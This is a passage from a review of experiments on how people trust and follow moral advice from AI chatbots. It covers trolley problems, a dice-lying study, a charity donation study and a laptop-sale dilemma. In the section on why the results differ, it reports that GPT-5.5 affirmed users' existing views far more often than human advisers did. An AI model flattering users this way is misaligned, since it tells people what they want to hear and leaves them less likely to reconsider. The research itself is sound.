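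Even the seven points may not be entirely due to aversion to AI. The labels identified both sources, so participants also learned that the other answer came from an expert. Some may have switched because they respected the expert, without thinking less of the AI. Separating these explanations would require a version of the experiment that labels only one answer at a time.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who read the advice chose GPT-4 less often than the first group, who had not read it. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether it is all right to move unattended beach gear. Appiah said clearly what to do in these cases, while GPT-4 was more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, but it suggests that participants were reacting to the content of the answers as well as to the labels.

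### What people doubt about an AI adviser

Someone may think a machine is clever and still not want its moral advice. Cadets' comments in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, show this. Some cadets received advice from a robot called SIEMA and others from a human. One cadet wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness. He only sees the end goal." Another thought SIEMA probably had decent information behind its suggestion, but did not completely trust its moral reasoning. A third called it "useful for intel". These comments show what kinds of doubt people have, but not how common each kind is.

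An earlier experiment, *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), measured trust in an adviser's ability separately from trust in its morals. When the advice was to act, participants trusted the robot's ability more than the human's, by 5.2 to 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 7. When the advice was to do nothing, they trusted the human's ability slightly more, but that difference could be chance. Moral trust depended strongly on the advice, with higher scores for advisers who recommended acting. The result is better evidence that the two kinds of trust can differ than it is of how people see ChatGPT, because the experiment used robots from before the era of chatbots.

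People's attitudes to AI in moral matters also depend on what the AI is asked to do. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared making a moral decision with checking whether people comply with moral standards. Among 302 participants, those asked about checking preferred AI more than those asked about deciding, by about a third of a standard deviation. In their explanations, 35% of those asked about checking mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about deciding. People may therefore accept an AI that checks an expense claim against the rules more readily than one that advises them whether to report a colleague.

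An adviser's manner can also affect trust. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports a study suggesting that people trust an AI more when its style suits the seriousness of the situation, rather than always preferring a friendly AI or a logical one.

### Who trusts AI more?

The religious Americans who ask chatbots for moral advice more often may also think more highly of it, but the evidence for this is mixed. Zheng and colleagues asked their two samples whether chatbots are trusted authorities on moral advice. People who prayed and attended services more often were more likely to agree. In the first sample, of 348 people, this held after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. In the second, of 347, the link was small and no longer significant after these adjustments. In both samples,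 people who saw chatbots as moral authorities also asked them for advice more often.

Another possibility is that people turn to AI because they distrust other people. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) draws this conclusion from a Spanish-language experiment. For each of 30 situations, participants chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. Some situations raised factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and others raised emotional or moral ones, such as what to do about wanting revenge.

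Everett and colleagues, by contrast, report that people in England who are more inclined to trust other humans are also more inclined to trust automated technology, with a correlation of about 0.45. The link was weaker in Germany and Singapore. The two findings may be compatible, because participants can express trust in everybody or nobody on a rating scale but not in a forced choice. A participant who distrusts peers, adults and priests must still choose, and the chatbot is the only remaining option. That participant may have little faith in the chatbot either, so the choice is weak evidence that distrust of people creates trust in AI.

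According to Everett and colleagues, people who are more outgoing, agreeable, open to experience or competent with AI tend to trust it more in general. Age and gender have no consistent effect. For example, women trusted a robot police officer more than men did, but among older adults, men trusted assistive robots more than women did. Neither robot gave moral advice, and few studies have tested whether these traits predict trust in an AI that does.

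## Does AI moral advice change what people judge and do?

The 12-country experiment found that people can prefer human advisers and still be swayed by an AI. Researchers therefore measure the persuasion effect of advice, which is the change it causes in a person's judgment or behaviour. They compare people who received the advice with a control group or with their own earlier answers.

The comparison matters because people often act in line with advice that didn't influence them. If the laptop seller has already decided to keep her promise and ChatGPT tells her to keep it, she may report that she followed the advice, even though it didn't change her decision. Even advice chosen by coin toss would match her decision half the time.

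### Trolley problems

In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested the chatbot's influence in December 2022, three weeks after its release. They used two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can save the five by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

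Each participant read one version, along with an answer ChatGPT had given when the researchers asked whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, so the researchers could use its answers for both sides. Some participants learned that the answer came from an AI chatbot, while others saw the same text attributed to a "moral advisor". All participants then judged whether the sacrifice was right.

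The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma, most people who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of pushing the stranger, and most who read an argument against it disapproved. Putting ChatGPT's name on the advice made no detectable difference in the switch dilemma. In the bridge dilemma, ChatGPT's advice seemed to have less effect than the moral adviser's, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

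Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them may have been right, since some of the advice agreed with what they already thought. But people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups' answers should have been much the same if participants had been able to set the advice aside.

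Participants were more likely to see this influence in others than in themselves. Only 67% thought that other people in the study would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

The experiment probably overstates how much advice affects a typical reader. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the gist of the advice. That makes sense for studying people who took in the advice, but people who skim a chatbot's reply may be influenced less. The study also had no control group without advice, so it could measure only the difference between the effects of the two kinds of advice, not the effect of each.

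### From trolleys to everyday choices

Wolff's dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?* (University of Regensburg, 2026) included groups that received no advice. ChatGPT wrote recommendations of a few sentences, each with a reason, and participants saw the same text attributed to either an AI or a human.

The first study had 1,168 participants, mostly students. It used nine dilemmas at three levels of difficulty, from choosing between a train and a bus to life-and-death cases. The advice favoured either the rule-based option or the utilitarian one. The second study had 754 participants and used 20 everyday conflicts between a person's own interests and someone else's. The advice favoured either the selfish option or the unselfish one.

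Wolff reports the effects as odds ratios. Converted into percentages for an average participant and an average dilemma, they come to roughly the following.

| Choice measured | Without advice | Kind of advice | With advice from an AI | With advice from a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based option (first study) | 42% | Rule-based | 56% | 57% |
| Rule-based option (first study) | 42% | Utilitarian | 42% | 44% |
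| Selfish option (second study) | 37% | Selfish | 50% | 47% |
| Selfish option (second study) | 37% | Unselfish | 31% | 27% |

Every kind of advice except utilitarian advice had a statistically significant effect, regardless of who supposedly gave it. Selfish advice from an AI raised the chance of a selfish choice by about 13 percentage points.

In the first study, difficulty made no reliable difference to how often people followed the advice. Participants made the recommended choice 54.8% of the time with the AI and 54.1% of the time with the human expert. The advice favoured each side at random, so people who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. Participants therefore matched it only four or five percentage points more often than chance.

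Utilitarian advice failed to persuade people in Wolff's first study, although it had persuaded them in the bridge dilemma in Krügel and colleagues' earlier experiment. Wolff suggests that giving reasons may have backfired by drawing attention to the harm that utilitarian advice recommends. This doesn't fit the earlier result well, because ChatGPT's answers in that experiment also argued for the sacrifice. Differences between the samples may have mattered more, since Krügel and colleagues kept only people who remembered the advice and Wolff's first study did not.

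The AI and human advisers had similar effects overall. The one exception was that participants followed unselfish advice more often from a human when a stranger stood to benefit in an everyday dilemma. Wolff had expected the human adviser to have more influence in dilemmas involving friends or family, but found no such advantage.

In a third study, 361 people received advice from an AI and a human at the same time, with a photograph of the supposed human. When both advisers recommended the same option, participants' answers differed by about 25 points on a 100-point scale depending on which option it was. When the advisers disagreed, neither reliably influenced participants more than the other. Participants tended to side with whichever adviser they rated as more helpful, but Wolff points out that they may have found an adviser helpful because they already agreed with its advice.

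Wolff concludes that two advisers who agree are more persuasive than one. This is plausible, but the study had no group with a single adviser and used different dilemmas from the first two studies, so it can't show how much the second adviser added. In a fourth study, participants made a choice before receiving any advice, and most kept their original choice.

### Arguing with people who have already decided

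In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested advice that always opposed the participant's own view. They recruited 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants rated the sacrifice in the switch and bridge dilemmas on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". An experimenter then reminded each participant of their rating and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against it from five perspectives. GPT-4o had written these arguments in advance. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

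About a third of participants changed sides after receiving GPT-4o's argument (32.3% in the switch dilemma and 36.9% in the bridge dilemma). Changing sides could mean moving a single step, from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate". Some people would have changed their rating if the experimenter had just asked twice, and others may have felt that the experimenter expected them to reconsider. The study didn't include a group that received a human's argument or a group that received no argument, so it can't show how many of these changes GPT-4o caused.

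Older participants changed sides more often than younger ones (39% versus 23% in the switch dilemma and 41% versus 32% in the bridge dilemma), but the difference was not statistically significant. Older participants moved significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma. In the bridge dilemma, the older people who changed sides had scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not.

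Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older participants used the argument to save mental effort. Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation, because only 12% of the older group had ever used an LLM, compared with 84% of the younger group. Watching an argument appear on screen word by word may be more impressive the first time.

Participants who said they trusted AI in general were no more likely to change sides. People who had found the original judgment difficult were more likely to change. In the switch dilemma, so were people who had been less confident in their original judgment. With only 130 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that people who say they distrust AI are safe from its influence.

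### Advice to lie for money

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants could earn money by lying, whereas approving of pushing a stranger in a hypothetical dilemma has no consequences for them. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, and higher numbers paid more. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers could detect lying across a group because honest rolls average about 3.5.

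The researchers first asked 367 other people to write advice for the die-rollers, encouraging either honesty or dishonesty. They used these texts to train GPT-J, an open-source language model that came out before ChatGPT, to write both kinds of advice. After screening for clarity, they kept 20 human and 20 AI texts of each kind. Some die-rollers learned whether a human or an AI had written their advice, others did not, and a control group read no advice.

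People lied more when advised to lie, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. Both results held whether the advice came from a human or an AI, and whether or not people were told which. This is stronger evidence of influence than answers to a trolley problem, because the advice changed what people did when they had money to gain. It doesn't show how often a chatbot would recommend lying, since the researchers had trained the model, GPT-J, to give that advice.

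Leib and colleagues note that people are more willing to break a rule for profit when they can justify it, and that advice can supply the justification. In their study, people had to give up money to follow the honest advice but could take it if they followed the dishonest advice. If the same applies to the laptop, a seller who would like the extra money may find it easier to accept an argument that $300 is a fair market price than an argument for keeping her promise.

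Human and AI advice can affect choices about money differently. In Babin and Chauhan's 2026 study of economic games, which Maier and colleagues cite, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it than after receiving AI advice.

### Advice about a donation

People in those experiments could not reply to the advice they received. Maier and colleagues instead let people discuss a donation with GPT-5.5 or with another participant. Each decision-maker entered a real lottery with a £97 prize and chose how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. A control group decided without talking to anyone. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers, so there were only about 420 decision-makers across the three groups.

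Participants rated GPT-5.5 as more trustworthy than the human advisers, with averages of 5.64 and 4.35 on a seven-point scale. They also found its advice more convincing (5.01 versus 3.45). Both gaps are about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment.

Donations did not follow the ratings. People who talked to GPT-5.5 gave £25.8 on average, those who talked to a human gave £28.3, and those who received no advice gave £30.4. None of the differences was statistically significant.

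| Comparison | Difference in average donation | p-value | Bayes factor in favour of no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and no advice | £4.6 lower with GPT-5.5 | 0.113 | 2.37 |
| GPT-5.5 and a human | £2.5 lower with GPT-5.5 | 0.362 | 5.21 |
| A human and no advice | £2.1 lower with a human | 0.477 | 5.92 |

A nonsignificant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Maier and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor of 5.21 means the data were about five times as likely if GPT-5.5 and the human advisers had the same effect as they were if the effects differed. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the experiment should now be about 84% confident that there is no difference.

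Comparing GPT-5.5's advice with no advice best measures the AI's own influence, but the Bayes factor in favor of no difference is only 2.37. Someone who started out thinking a difference and no difference were equally likely should now be only about 70% confident that there is no difference.

The Bayes factors also depend on how large a difference the researchers assumed was likely. They used a standard assumption that any true difference has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.7 standard deviations, or about £17 in this experiment. The results fit the hypothesis of no difference better than this one, which gives a lot of weight to large differences. This is evidence that talking to GPT-5.5 did not change average donations by £20, but it is little evidence against a change of £3 or £4.

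The donation figures are consistent with a similar range of effects. Compared with no advice, a rough 95% interval for the change in the average donation runs from a £10 fall to a £1 rise. A £10 fall would be a third of what people gave without advice. Even a much smaller change could add up to a lot of money if millions of people consulted the same chatbot about their giving.

The Bayes factors concern averages, so the conversations may still have changed how much some people gave. If GPT-5.5 had persuaded some people to give £20 more and an equal number to give £20 less, the average would be the same as if it had persuaded no one. But what people said they would give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave after it, so such large changes were probably uncommon.

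The design may also have kept donations from changing. People in the two advice groups, unlike the control group, had to name an amount before the conversation, and they may have been reluctant to change it. GPT-5.5 might have had more influence on people who started the conversation undecided.

### Following advice in everyday life

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about three-quarters of people said they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice. That rate does not necessarily conflict with the donation experiment, because it includes people who would have called their sister or updated their CV anyway. The trial had no group of people with the same kinds of problem who received no advice, so it can't show how many people acted because of the advice. The control group, which received suggestions about hobbies from GPT-4o, followed them less often, but that may only show that people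 are more willing to act on a personal problem than on a hobby.

Giving GPT-4o background information about participants, such as their age and their answers to questions about the problem, made them more likely to follow its advice. The researchers randomly chose whose information to give the model. These people followed the advice 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the other participants. The effect is small, but a chatbot that stores months of conversation has far more information about its user than GPT-4o had here.

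Participants were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This is some evidence that they weren't just doing what they had already planned, although the study did not vary how surprising the advice was. The length of GPT-4o's messages was unrelated to whether people followed the advice, which is slight evidence against the idea that people act on chatbot advice because it is long.

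People with moderately severe problems followed the advice most often. Those who described their problem as very severe followed it least often, but 62% still reported doing so. Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow it. Luettgau and colleagues don't know why. These groups may trust the chatbot more or bring it problems that are easier to act on.

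The high rates don't show that people would follow bad advice just as readily. A safety filter checked each message and replaced any that looked harmful before participants saw it. Few messages needed replacing, since a later review found that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages might have contained harmful advice.

The advice did not make people happier than a chat about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but so did those who followed suggestions about hobbies. This may be because people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to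 take advice and to feel better. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot was better than talking to nobody.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably who decided what the adviser would recommend. In the experiments on trolley problems, everyday dilemmas and dice, the researchers fixed the direction of the advice, so it pushed everyone in a group the same way or, in Tamura's study, always against the person's own view. GPT-5.5 could adapt its advice to the person it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues asked the model outright how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of only £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9.

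Maier and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 ended up close to the human advisers because it accommodated each user's perspective. It also affirmed what people had in mind far more often than the human advisers did. An adviser like this can seem convincing without changing much, because someone who wants to give £20 hears good reasons for giving about £20. It might still make people less likely to reconsider, but comparing average donations would not detect that.

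This makes it risky to predict a chatbot's influence from the opinions it states when a researcher questions it. Someone who knew only that GPT-5.5 favoured giving everything away might have expected it to raise donations sharply. It also means the donation result may not apply to a chatbot pursuing a particular goal. GPT-5.5 might have changed what people gave if the researchers had told it to raise as much as possible for the charity.

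Conversation could make advice more or less persuasive. The laptop seller can tell a chatbot that her uncle is short of money, and it can respond to that point, which a fixed paragraph cannot do. But she can also steer the conversation towards the answer she wants. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who asked more questions and raised more objections were no more or less likely to follow the advice. None of these experiments compared the same recommendation given in conversation and as fixed text, so the effect of conversation itself remains unknown.

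The quality of the reasons given for the advice may also explain some of the variation. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites the finding by Landes and colleagues that people seldom adopted moral advice that was badly justified.

In the dice experiment, advice to lie changed behaviour that affected people's pay, which is evidence that AI advice can have an effect when real money is involved, not only on opinions about imaginary cases. Whether the advice agrees with a person's interests may matter more. People could gain money by following the advice to lie, but had to agree to give some up to follow the advice to donate. Donating also cost less than it appeared to, since participants would lose the money only if they won the lottery.

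## Do people follow the reasons or only the recommendation?

People may change their judgment after AI moral advice because the reasons convinced them or because they deferred to the recommendation, and the change alone doesn't show which. To find out, Landes and colleagues varied the adviser's standing in two studies, and in a third they kept the recommendation the same and varied the reasons. All participants lived in the UK, and GPT-4o had written the crucial advice in advance.

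### A philosopher, a chatbot and an adviser that talks nonsense

In the first study, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. Besides the laptop dilemma, these included a choice between a friend's birthday party and a concert by a favourite band. Each dilemma came with four sentences in favour of the selfish or the unselfish option, supposedly written by either ChatGPT or the philosopher Frederick Shields. Participants then marked on a 100-point slider what they thought should be done. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read unselfish advice. They rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) and, when the advice was unselfish, as more trustworthy. But advice attributed to him was not detectably more persuasive.

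This is weak evidence that people ignore an adviser's standing, because Shields and ChatGPT had such similar reliability ratings. If persuasion rose in proportion to rated reliability, ChatGPT would have been about 11% less persuasive than Shields. That is a point and a half on the slider, too small a difference for the study to detect. The published figures imply that the two advisers' effects could have differed by up to 9 points in one direction or 13 in the other, and 13 points is the size of the whole effect.

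The second study made the difference in standing much larger. Landes and colleagues told 490 people they were helping test an experimental model called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. Participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then asked AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on another dilemma. The researchers had told GPT-4o to give half of the participants useful advice and the other half advice that looked useful but wasn't. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't pulling their weight, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant.

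Participants noticed the difference between the advisers, rating the useful one's quality at 38 on average and the useless one's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. Everyone then saw their original dilemma again, this time with the four sentences of sensible advice GPT-4o had written for the first study, presented as AdviceAI's. After selfish advice, judgments moved about 18 points in the selfish direction, whether AdviceAI had been useful or useless before. After unselfish advice, they moved about 6 points in the unselfish direction if AdviceAI had been useful before and 11 if it had been useless.

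These figures are much better evidence than those from the first study. They make it unlikely that a record of nonsense reduced AdviceAI's influence by more than about a fifth. One complication is that the useless adviser's average rating rose from −33 to about 1 after a single sensible reply, though it was still 30 points below the useful adviser's. Some participants may have decided that AdviceAI had improved.

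The result rules out one simple explanation, that people deferred to the adviser because it had earned their confidence. It doesn't show whether they saw for themselves that AdviceAI's reasons were good or accepted its recommendation because the reply looked competent.

### Good reasons, no reasons and squirrels

Landes and colleagues ran a third study with 663 people, who all received advice from the useful version of AdviceAI. This time the advice was always selfish and came in three forms. The first gave the reasons from the earlier studies, such as the fair market price and the uses of an extra $100. The second recommended selling the laptop for more money and then restated the dilemma neutrally, to match the length of the reasoned advice. The third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, and that "mythical fortune-telling squirrels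 predict that selling for more will make you a legend".

Advice without reasons moved judgments 6.9 points towards the selfish option, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not a statistically significant difference from advice without reasons. Advice with absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way, towards keeping the promise.

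Participants could tell the versions of the advice apart. When AdviceAI gave good reasons, they agreed most strongly that it had backed up its recommendation, and they said this version made them rethink more than the one without reasons. They mostly denied that a recommendation from AdviceAI was in itself a reason to change their answer, yet those who read only a recommendation changed their answers too.

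### The bridge dilemma with and without an argument

A larger experiment found the same thing with a harder choice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) returned to the dilemma about pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five people. They reused two answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, one for pushing and one against. For half of the participants, they deleted the argument and left only the one sentence of advice. They also attributed each answer to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". They ran the experiment in May 2023 and analyzed the responses of the 1,269 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice.

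| Adviser | Advice | Approved of pushing, with an argument | Approved of pushing, without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser | Don't push | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |

None of the differences between advice with and without an argument was statistically significant. When the advice came with an argument, approval of pushing was 50 percentage points higher after advice to push than after advice not to, averaged over the two advisers. Without an argument, the gap was about 57 points. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that arguments increased the influence of the advice by three points at most, and may have reduced it. This is stronger evidence than the laptop study provides, but it concerns a decision that almost nobody has to make, and it excludes everyone who forgot the advice.

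As in the laptop study, people rated advice more highly when it came with an argument. On a scale from 0 to 6, their average plausibility rating for ChatGPT's advice was 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one.

### Why would reasons make so little difference?

Landes and colleagues suggest that people apply a rule of thumb, "seems good enough". The reader skims the advice for signs that something is wrong and, if she finds none, lets the recommendation count without working out whether the reasons support it. People treat code or a routine email from a chatbot the same way when they just want something that works. This would explain why earlier nonsense from AdviceAI did no harm while nonsense in the advice itself did, since the reader checks only the reply in front of her. This is still deference, because the recommendation sways her rather than the reasons, but it depends on her finding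 nothing wrong. Landes and colleagues find it worrying in moral matters, partly because someone who only looks for red flags learns little about why an act is right.

The rule doesn't explain why the squirrel argument backfired. Someone who rejects bad advice should keep her original view, but participants moved 7 points away from the advice. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that people give bad information more weight than good. Participants may also have concluded that an adviser who resorted to squirrels had no good reason for selling, in which case they were responding to reasons after all. Or some people may move towards the unselfish answer when asked a second time. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that answered twice without advice.

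Krügel and colleagues argue instead that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, so they seize on any advice that gets them out of one and then look for a justification. As evidence, they cite ratings from participants who had followed reasoned advice. These participants gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral adviser (2.79 against 3.19), but found the identical text more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues think that people who could not appeal to the adviser's authority made up for it by rating the argument more highly.

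The ratings fit that explanation but don't establish it. Krügel and colleagues argue that random assignment should have made the groups alike, and so reject the opposite explanation, that people followed the advice because they found it plausible. But random assignment can't exclude this, because the name ChatGPT could itself have made the text seem more plausible. They also didn't measure anyone's discomfort. The version published in 2026, *Justification optional*, is more cautious and says only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape".

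The "seems good enough" rule applies more widely because it doesn't depend on distress, and few people would be deeply distressed over a laptop. Wolff similarly concludes that people readily use AI advice to save effort in moral decisions. The rule also fits an independent experiment on flawed explanations. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one scenario each, with a picture, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a step-by-step explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The researchers left some explanations intact and damaged others by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

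| Explanation | People who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

People agreed less with the verdict when the explanation contained a contradiction or invented material, but a missing step made little difference. People who overlooked an error agreed about as much as those who had read an intact explanation. A confident tone reduced the share who reported an error from 47% to 40.5% without changing agreement. We would expect these results if readers looked for something visibly wrong and otherwise accepted the verdict.

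Missing steps matter more in practice than mentions of squirrels. When Park and colleagues checked unaltered explanations from six AI models, missing steps were the most common fault, appearing in roughly 56–68% of them. Some readers may reasonably have accepted a gap because the missing step was obvious. But the researchers asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and people who read a chatbot's advice at home get no such prompt.

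### Could reasons still matter?

The laptop study and the bridge study both removed reasons that people could easily supply for themselves. The seller can see without ChatGPT's help that $300 is more than $200. Even the version without reasons recommended selling "for more money", which is the main reason for selling. The bridge scenario itself mentions the five lives. Some participants who appeared to defer may therefore have thought the matter through. A better test would use a reason that readers could not have thought of, such as a legal rule they had never heard of.

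Reasons may also matter more when the recommendation is surprising. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had people answer 18 trolley-type dilemmas aloud after hearing a robotic voice answer them. Participants believed the voice belonged to an AI, but a researcher was playing recordings. In 12 of the dilemmas, the voice chose an option that most people reject. Some participants heard only its choice, and others also heard a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. Venerina and colleagues report that the reasoning increased conformity by 0.8 standard deviations, almost to the level they found when six actors on a video call all gave the same unpopular answer.

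That would be a large effect, and it contradicts the other two studies. But the paper's description of its conformity score is confusing. The score measures the distance from answers derived from a control group that heard no advice. Venerina and colleagues count a small distance as conformity, even though the voice was supposed to contradict that group. The study was also small, with 165 people in four groups. Its finding is a good reason to repeat the laptop study with less predictable advice, but not yet a reason to reject the laptop study's result.

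The laptop study is also limited because AdviceAI only recommended the selfish option. Landes and colleagues chose this because selfish advice had influenced people more in their second study. But people may need little persuading to do what earns them money, as in the dice experiment, and might need an argument before they follow advice to give money up. In the bridge study, arguments made no difference in either direction, but participants had nothing to gain from either answer.

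The laptop study also can't establish that advice works equally well with good reasons and with none. Judgments moved about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 point in favour of no reasons to 7 points in favour of good ones, and a true difference near the top of that range would mean that good reasons double the effect of a bare recommendation. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that people change their judgments without being given reasons than that reasons add nothing.

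Finally, the advice in both studies was short, and participants could not reply to it. Someone who argues with a chatbot for ten minutes has more chance to take in its reasons. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to reason from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, when participants judged the dilemmas again on their own, much of the change remained. The gap between the groups had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations on a measure of rule-based thinking, and from 0.98 to 0.73 on a measure of utilitarian thinking.

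Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. This is plausible, and Landes and colleagues expect that a change based on deference, like the one they found, may soon fade. But participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiment saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent. The experiment also had no chatbot that discussed the dilemmas at equal length without giving reasons, so it is hard to say whether conversation makes people think harder about the reasons or just gives the recommendation more time to influence them.

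### Choosing an adviser by its reasons

People do seem to notice reasons when they choose whom to ask. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. In one dilemma, a person who is behind on a work presentation has to decide whether to skip the 30th birthday party of a close friend, Maya. Participants who put caring for friends above personal achievement saw these replies:

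- Go to the party, because being there honours the care that Maya has always shown you.
- Go to the party, because handling both commitments will build your reputation for composure.
- Stay at home, because caring for Maya should be sustainable, and you are too worn out to be good company.

For each dilemma, participants said which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. The most common choice, at 40%, was the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, like the one that advises staying at home out of care for Maya. The chatbot that matched both their values and the expected decision received 31% of choices, and the one that matched only the decision received 29%.

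Participants seemed to care more about an adviser's reasons than its verdict, but the verdict was "opposite" only to the decision that the researchers inferred from the questionnaire. A person who values friendship may still badly want to stay at home and prepare. The most popular chatbot recommends what that person already wanted to do and assures her that a good friend would do it. The results also don't show a general preference for shared values, because when two chatbots both recommended the expected decision, participants did not reliably prefer the one that shared their values. That may be partly because the reasons were too similar, since a separate group of readers rated such pairs only 3.02 out of 5 for distinctness.

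The preference faded when participants chose among the same chatbots for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the chatbots would recommend. No chatbot was reliably chosen more often than the others. Participants chose "none" 12% of the time when the chatbot would only give advice and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

The two results can both be right, because Park and colleagues measured which adviser people would pick, while Landes and colleagues measured how much advice influenced them. The laptop study found a similar split, as participants rated the reasoned advice higher but followed it no more reliably. Someone might choose a chatbot because she likes its reasoning, and then follow its recommendations without much checking.

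### People who would rather not see the reasons

Every participant in these experiments saw any reasons the adviser gave. Outside an experiment, people can avoid the reasons, and they may want to if the reasons would make a profitable choice uncomfortable. Chan (2026) tested this in *Preference for Explainable AI*, using loans rather than moral advice. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they had to allocate a loan between two unemployed borrowers, one classed by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when given the option.

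Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than others to see the scores and more likely to skip the explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped it about 10 percentage points more often than people on neutral pay. The gap almost vanished when the researcher replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants skipped the explanation because they had something to lose by looking, and not just to avoid extra reading. When explanations revealed that the AI marked down women or non-white borrowers, participants became more likely to override its profitable recommendation.

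In this case, the reasons changed what people did, and some people avoided the reasons when changing their behavior would cost them money. The laptop seller can avoid the reasons too, by asking ChatGPT for a one-word answer or by closing the app once it tells her to take the $300.

People also skip explanations because they don't see the use of them. In a second experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the applicant's employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned that the applicant had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the cause, they now knew that the label was probably wrong. But they offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before. They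 offered more only after the experimenter took them through the logic.

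## When is it a mistake to defer on a moral question?

A laptop seller who closes the app as soon as ChatGPT tells her to take the $300 has accepted a moral verdict without hearing a reason for it. Even before chatbots existed, philosophers argued about whether that is a mistake. They disagree about taking a friend's word on whether it is wrong to eat animals, though none of them objects to taking her word on whether animals can suffer.

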